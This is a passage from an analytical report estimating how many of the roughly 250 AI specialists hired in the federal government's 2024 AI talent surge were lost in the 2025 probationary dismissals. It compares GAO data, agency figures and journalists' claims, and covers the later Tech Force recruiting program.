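The US Digital Corps offers a partial check on the 10% estimate. In August 2024, GSA took on 70 fellows for two years, more than 40 of them for AI-related projects. *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (Kuang, 2026) reports that 71 fellows graduated in summer 2026 and that 87% of them were staying in government full time. Kuang, who directs the program, does not say when the graduates joined. They can't all have come from the 2024 intake of 70, but the length of the fellowship suggests that most did.

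If at least 45 of the 71 joined in 2024, and the AI fellows were as likely to finish as the others, the Digital Corps alone would have had more surge hires in April 2025 than the 25 Quirarte estimates for the entire government. Her estimate therefore looks too low, unless she left the fellows out or some of them lost their jobs and later returned. Even so, most of the 250 may have left by then.

### Why recent hires were exposed

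Most new federal employees have few job protections during a probationary or trial period, which generally lasts one or two years. On January 20, 2025, OPM told agencies to list all their probationary employees within four days and decide whom to keep. On February 14, an email to agencies' human capital chiefs repeated a request to remove those who weren't "mission critical" by February 17. GAO's *Executive Actions Reshaped Probationary Employment Rules and Reduced Staff Levels* (2026) gives this timeline.

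Whether surge hires were still on probation in February 2025 depended largely on how long their probation lasted. A two-year period covered anyone who had joined since October 2023, while a one-year period covered only people who had joined after mid-February 2024. Some of the 172 people hired by the end of March 2024 had therefore probably just completed their probation, while almost everyone hired later was still at risk of dismissal.

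The courts gave dismissed employees little lasting help. Judges ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate probationary employees, but higher courts put those orders on hold. In September 2025 a federal court in California ruled that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to dismiss probationary employees, and the government appealed.

According to Bennett, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative led by Elon Musk, fired hundreds of recent technology hires as part of its wider dismissal of probationary and term employees.

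DOGE also took over the US Digital Service, which became the US DOGE Service. On February 14 it dismissed dozens of staff by email, citing "restructuring and changes to USDS's mission". One of those dismissed put the number at about 50, out of a staff of more than 200, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Dozens of employees at U.S. DOGE Service dismissed* (2025). Another knew of 29 dismissals. But the takeover probably explains few of the surge's losses, because the task force had expected only eight AI hires at the Digital Service by the end of August 2024.

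The cuts at GSA probably affected more surge hires. Employees there expected the agency to lose at least 100 people, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to cut at least 100 employees, feds inside the agency say* (2025). The dismissals included "a significant number" of people in the Digital Corps and the Presidential Innovation Fellows, and two employees saw no pattern in who was dismissed. Musk also eliminated 18F, GSA's technology consulting office. The task force had not listed 18F among the surge's hiring pathways, so the government may have lost many experienced technologists but few surge hires when the office closed.

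Some of the hires would have left in 2025 anyway. The surge's 32 Innovation Fellows had one-year terms due to end in spring and summer 2025, so agencies would have lost them even without a purge. The fellowship program survived, and GSA launched a new class in 2026.

### Losses by agency

The most detailed evidence on AI staff comes from the IRS. Between January and May 2025, its research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full or part time, about 10% of the unit's staff, officials told GAO. Most had directly designed, developed or overseen AI projects.

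Other IRS teams lost a larger share of their staff. The AI governance team lost over three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. A separate AI team under the chief technology officer lost half its people, and the officer paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects.

None of these figures is a count of surge hires. The 63 included retirees, people who accepted the government's deferred resignation offer, and dismissed probationary employees, but GAO does not give a number for each group. The dismissed employees included AI experts with substantial training and experience. The IRS later rehired some of them, but others had found work elsewhere. Many of the AI staff who stayed or came back moved to other duties because their unit was short of people. A count of those who remained in government would therefore understate the IRS's loss of AI capacity.

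The evidence from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is weaker. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) reports that the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees there. That could have badly damaged the US AI Safety Institute, a NIST body that had led much of the Biden administration's work on AI policy. But Frazier overstates the figure by treating it as a loss of about 500 AI experts. It counts planned dismissals, and it covers probationary staff of every kind, including people working on semiconductor subsidies.

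It is unclear how many members the Homeland Security AI Corps kept after January 2025. It had more than 30 in October 2024, so it must have lost some if Quirarte's estimate of about 25 for the whole government is right.

Government-wide personnel data suggest that departures were on a smaller scale than Quirarte described. GAO examined 11 large agencies with health or safety missions, including Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. In 2025, 19% of their probationary employees left, compared with 15% of all employees. The gap was wider at the Department of Energy, where 34% of probationary employees and 19% of all employees left.

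If surge hires had left at the average rate for probationary employees, about 48 of the 250 would have left during the year. At the Department of Energy's rate, 85 would have left. Quirarte's estimate implies that about 225 had left by April.

AI hires probably did worse than average. GAO's sample leaves out GSA, the IRS and the former Digital Service, where much of the reported damage to technology teams occurred, and it includes many workers in other fields, such as health care. But one person's estimate is weak evidence for a loss of 90%, which would be almost five times the average rate.

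According to GAO, nearly 79% of the probationary employees who left did so voluntarily, about 18% left involuntarily, and the rest transferred to other agencies. These figures also make it less clear that the government "fired" the hires. However, the voluntary group includes people who took deferred resignation, some of whom probably expected to lose their jobs otherwise. Quirarte herself resigned, describing an environment in which people were "operating out of fear". Bennett's phrase "pushed out" can cover such resignations, but a record of dismissals would not include them.

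Government data could narrow the range. OPM released figures on probationary employees in March 2026, and GAO found them reliable enough for its audit. But the government has no personnel code for AI workers, so nobody can identify the surge hires in the data. Tracking recently hired data scientists would give a partial picture at best.

### The Trump administration's own hiring

The new administration also wanted more AI staff. In a memorandum on April 3, 2025, OMB director Russell Vought told agencies to focus on recruiting people with "demonstrated operational experience in designing, deploying, and scaling AI systems", as Bennett reported. The memorandum also strongly encouraged agencies to develop and retain technical staff, according to GAO.

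Vought's description is narrower than Biden's category of AI and AI-enabling roles, and fits a machine learning engineer much better than a privacy lawyer or a technical recruiter. The administration could therefore have wanted AI engineers but seen less need for some of the people the surge had hired to govern AI. Frazier considers a similar defense of the NIST cuts, that removing more cautious staff might speed up AI progress, and answers that NIST mostly carries out policies that others set. This is also a weak defense of the dismissals at GSA, where employees saw no pattern, and at the IRS, which later rehired some of the experts it had let go.

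Deirdre Mulligan, who had directed the White House's national AI office under Biden, told Bennett that the cuts would make many people "think twice" about government work. Job postings suggest that agencies were also looking for fewer people. Brookings found 160 federal postings for full-time roles explicitly requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its April 2026 report, compared with 318 technical postings that specified AI skills in 2024 alone. The two categories may not match exactly, and some recent postings for jobs meant to speed up AI adoption don't mention AI. But the drop is large, and it came during a general decline in federal hiring.

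The postings also make it unlikely that agencies reached the target of 500 hires without reporting it. Even if all 160 had appeared before the end of September 2025 and each had led to one hire, they would have accounted for less than a third of the target. Hires from late 2024, postings that filled several positions, and nontechnical roles could have added to that, but probably not enough to reach 500.

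The administration's main recruiting effort, the US Tech Force, began in December 2025, after the period for the 500 target had ended. It recruits early-career technologists for two years of government service, with help from private companies, and aimed for 1,000 people in its first cohort. On November 17, 2026, OPM director Scott Kupor said that "just about 500 engineers" had started work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor said the program was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson said it would reach its goal.

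Tech Force has run into some familiar problems. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained of lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, a GSA official, wrote in a post that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring for the program difficult, and GSA then temporarily placed him on leave. Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, points out that OPM is recruiting through dedicated technology programs and job announcements shared by several agencies, as the Biden administration did.

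In August 2026, OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans. It also set a government-wide goal for early-career workers to make up at least 33% of external hires, according to *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026), which describes both measures. Nearly 20,000 technology employees left their roles in 2025, according to OPM data cited in Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026). That is almost 80 times the number of people the surge had brought in by October 2024.

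By Kupor's count, Tech Force recruited about 500 people in eleven months, compared with just over 250 in a year for the surge. But his figure covers engineers in general, and he did not say how many work on AI, so it can't be measured against the 500 AI hires that agencies had planned. OPM has been clearer than it was during the surge about when it counts someone as hired. FedScoop reports that as of May 2026, Tech Force had hired roughly 200 people, of whom only 10 had started work.
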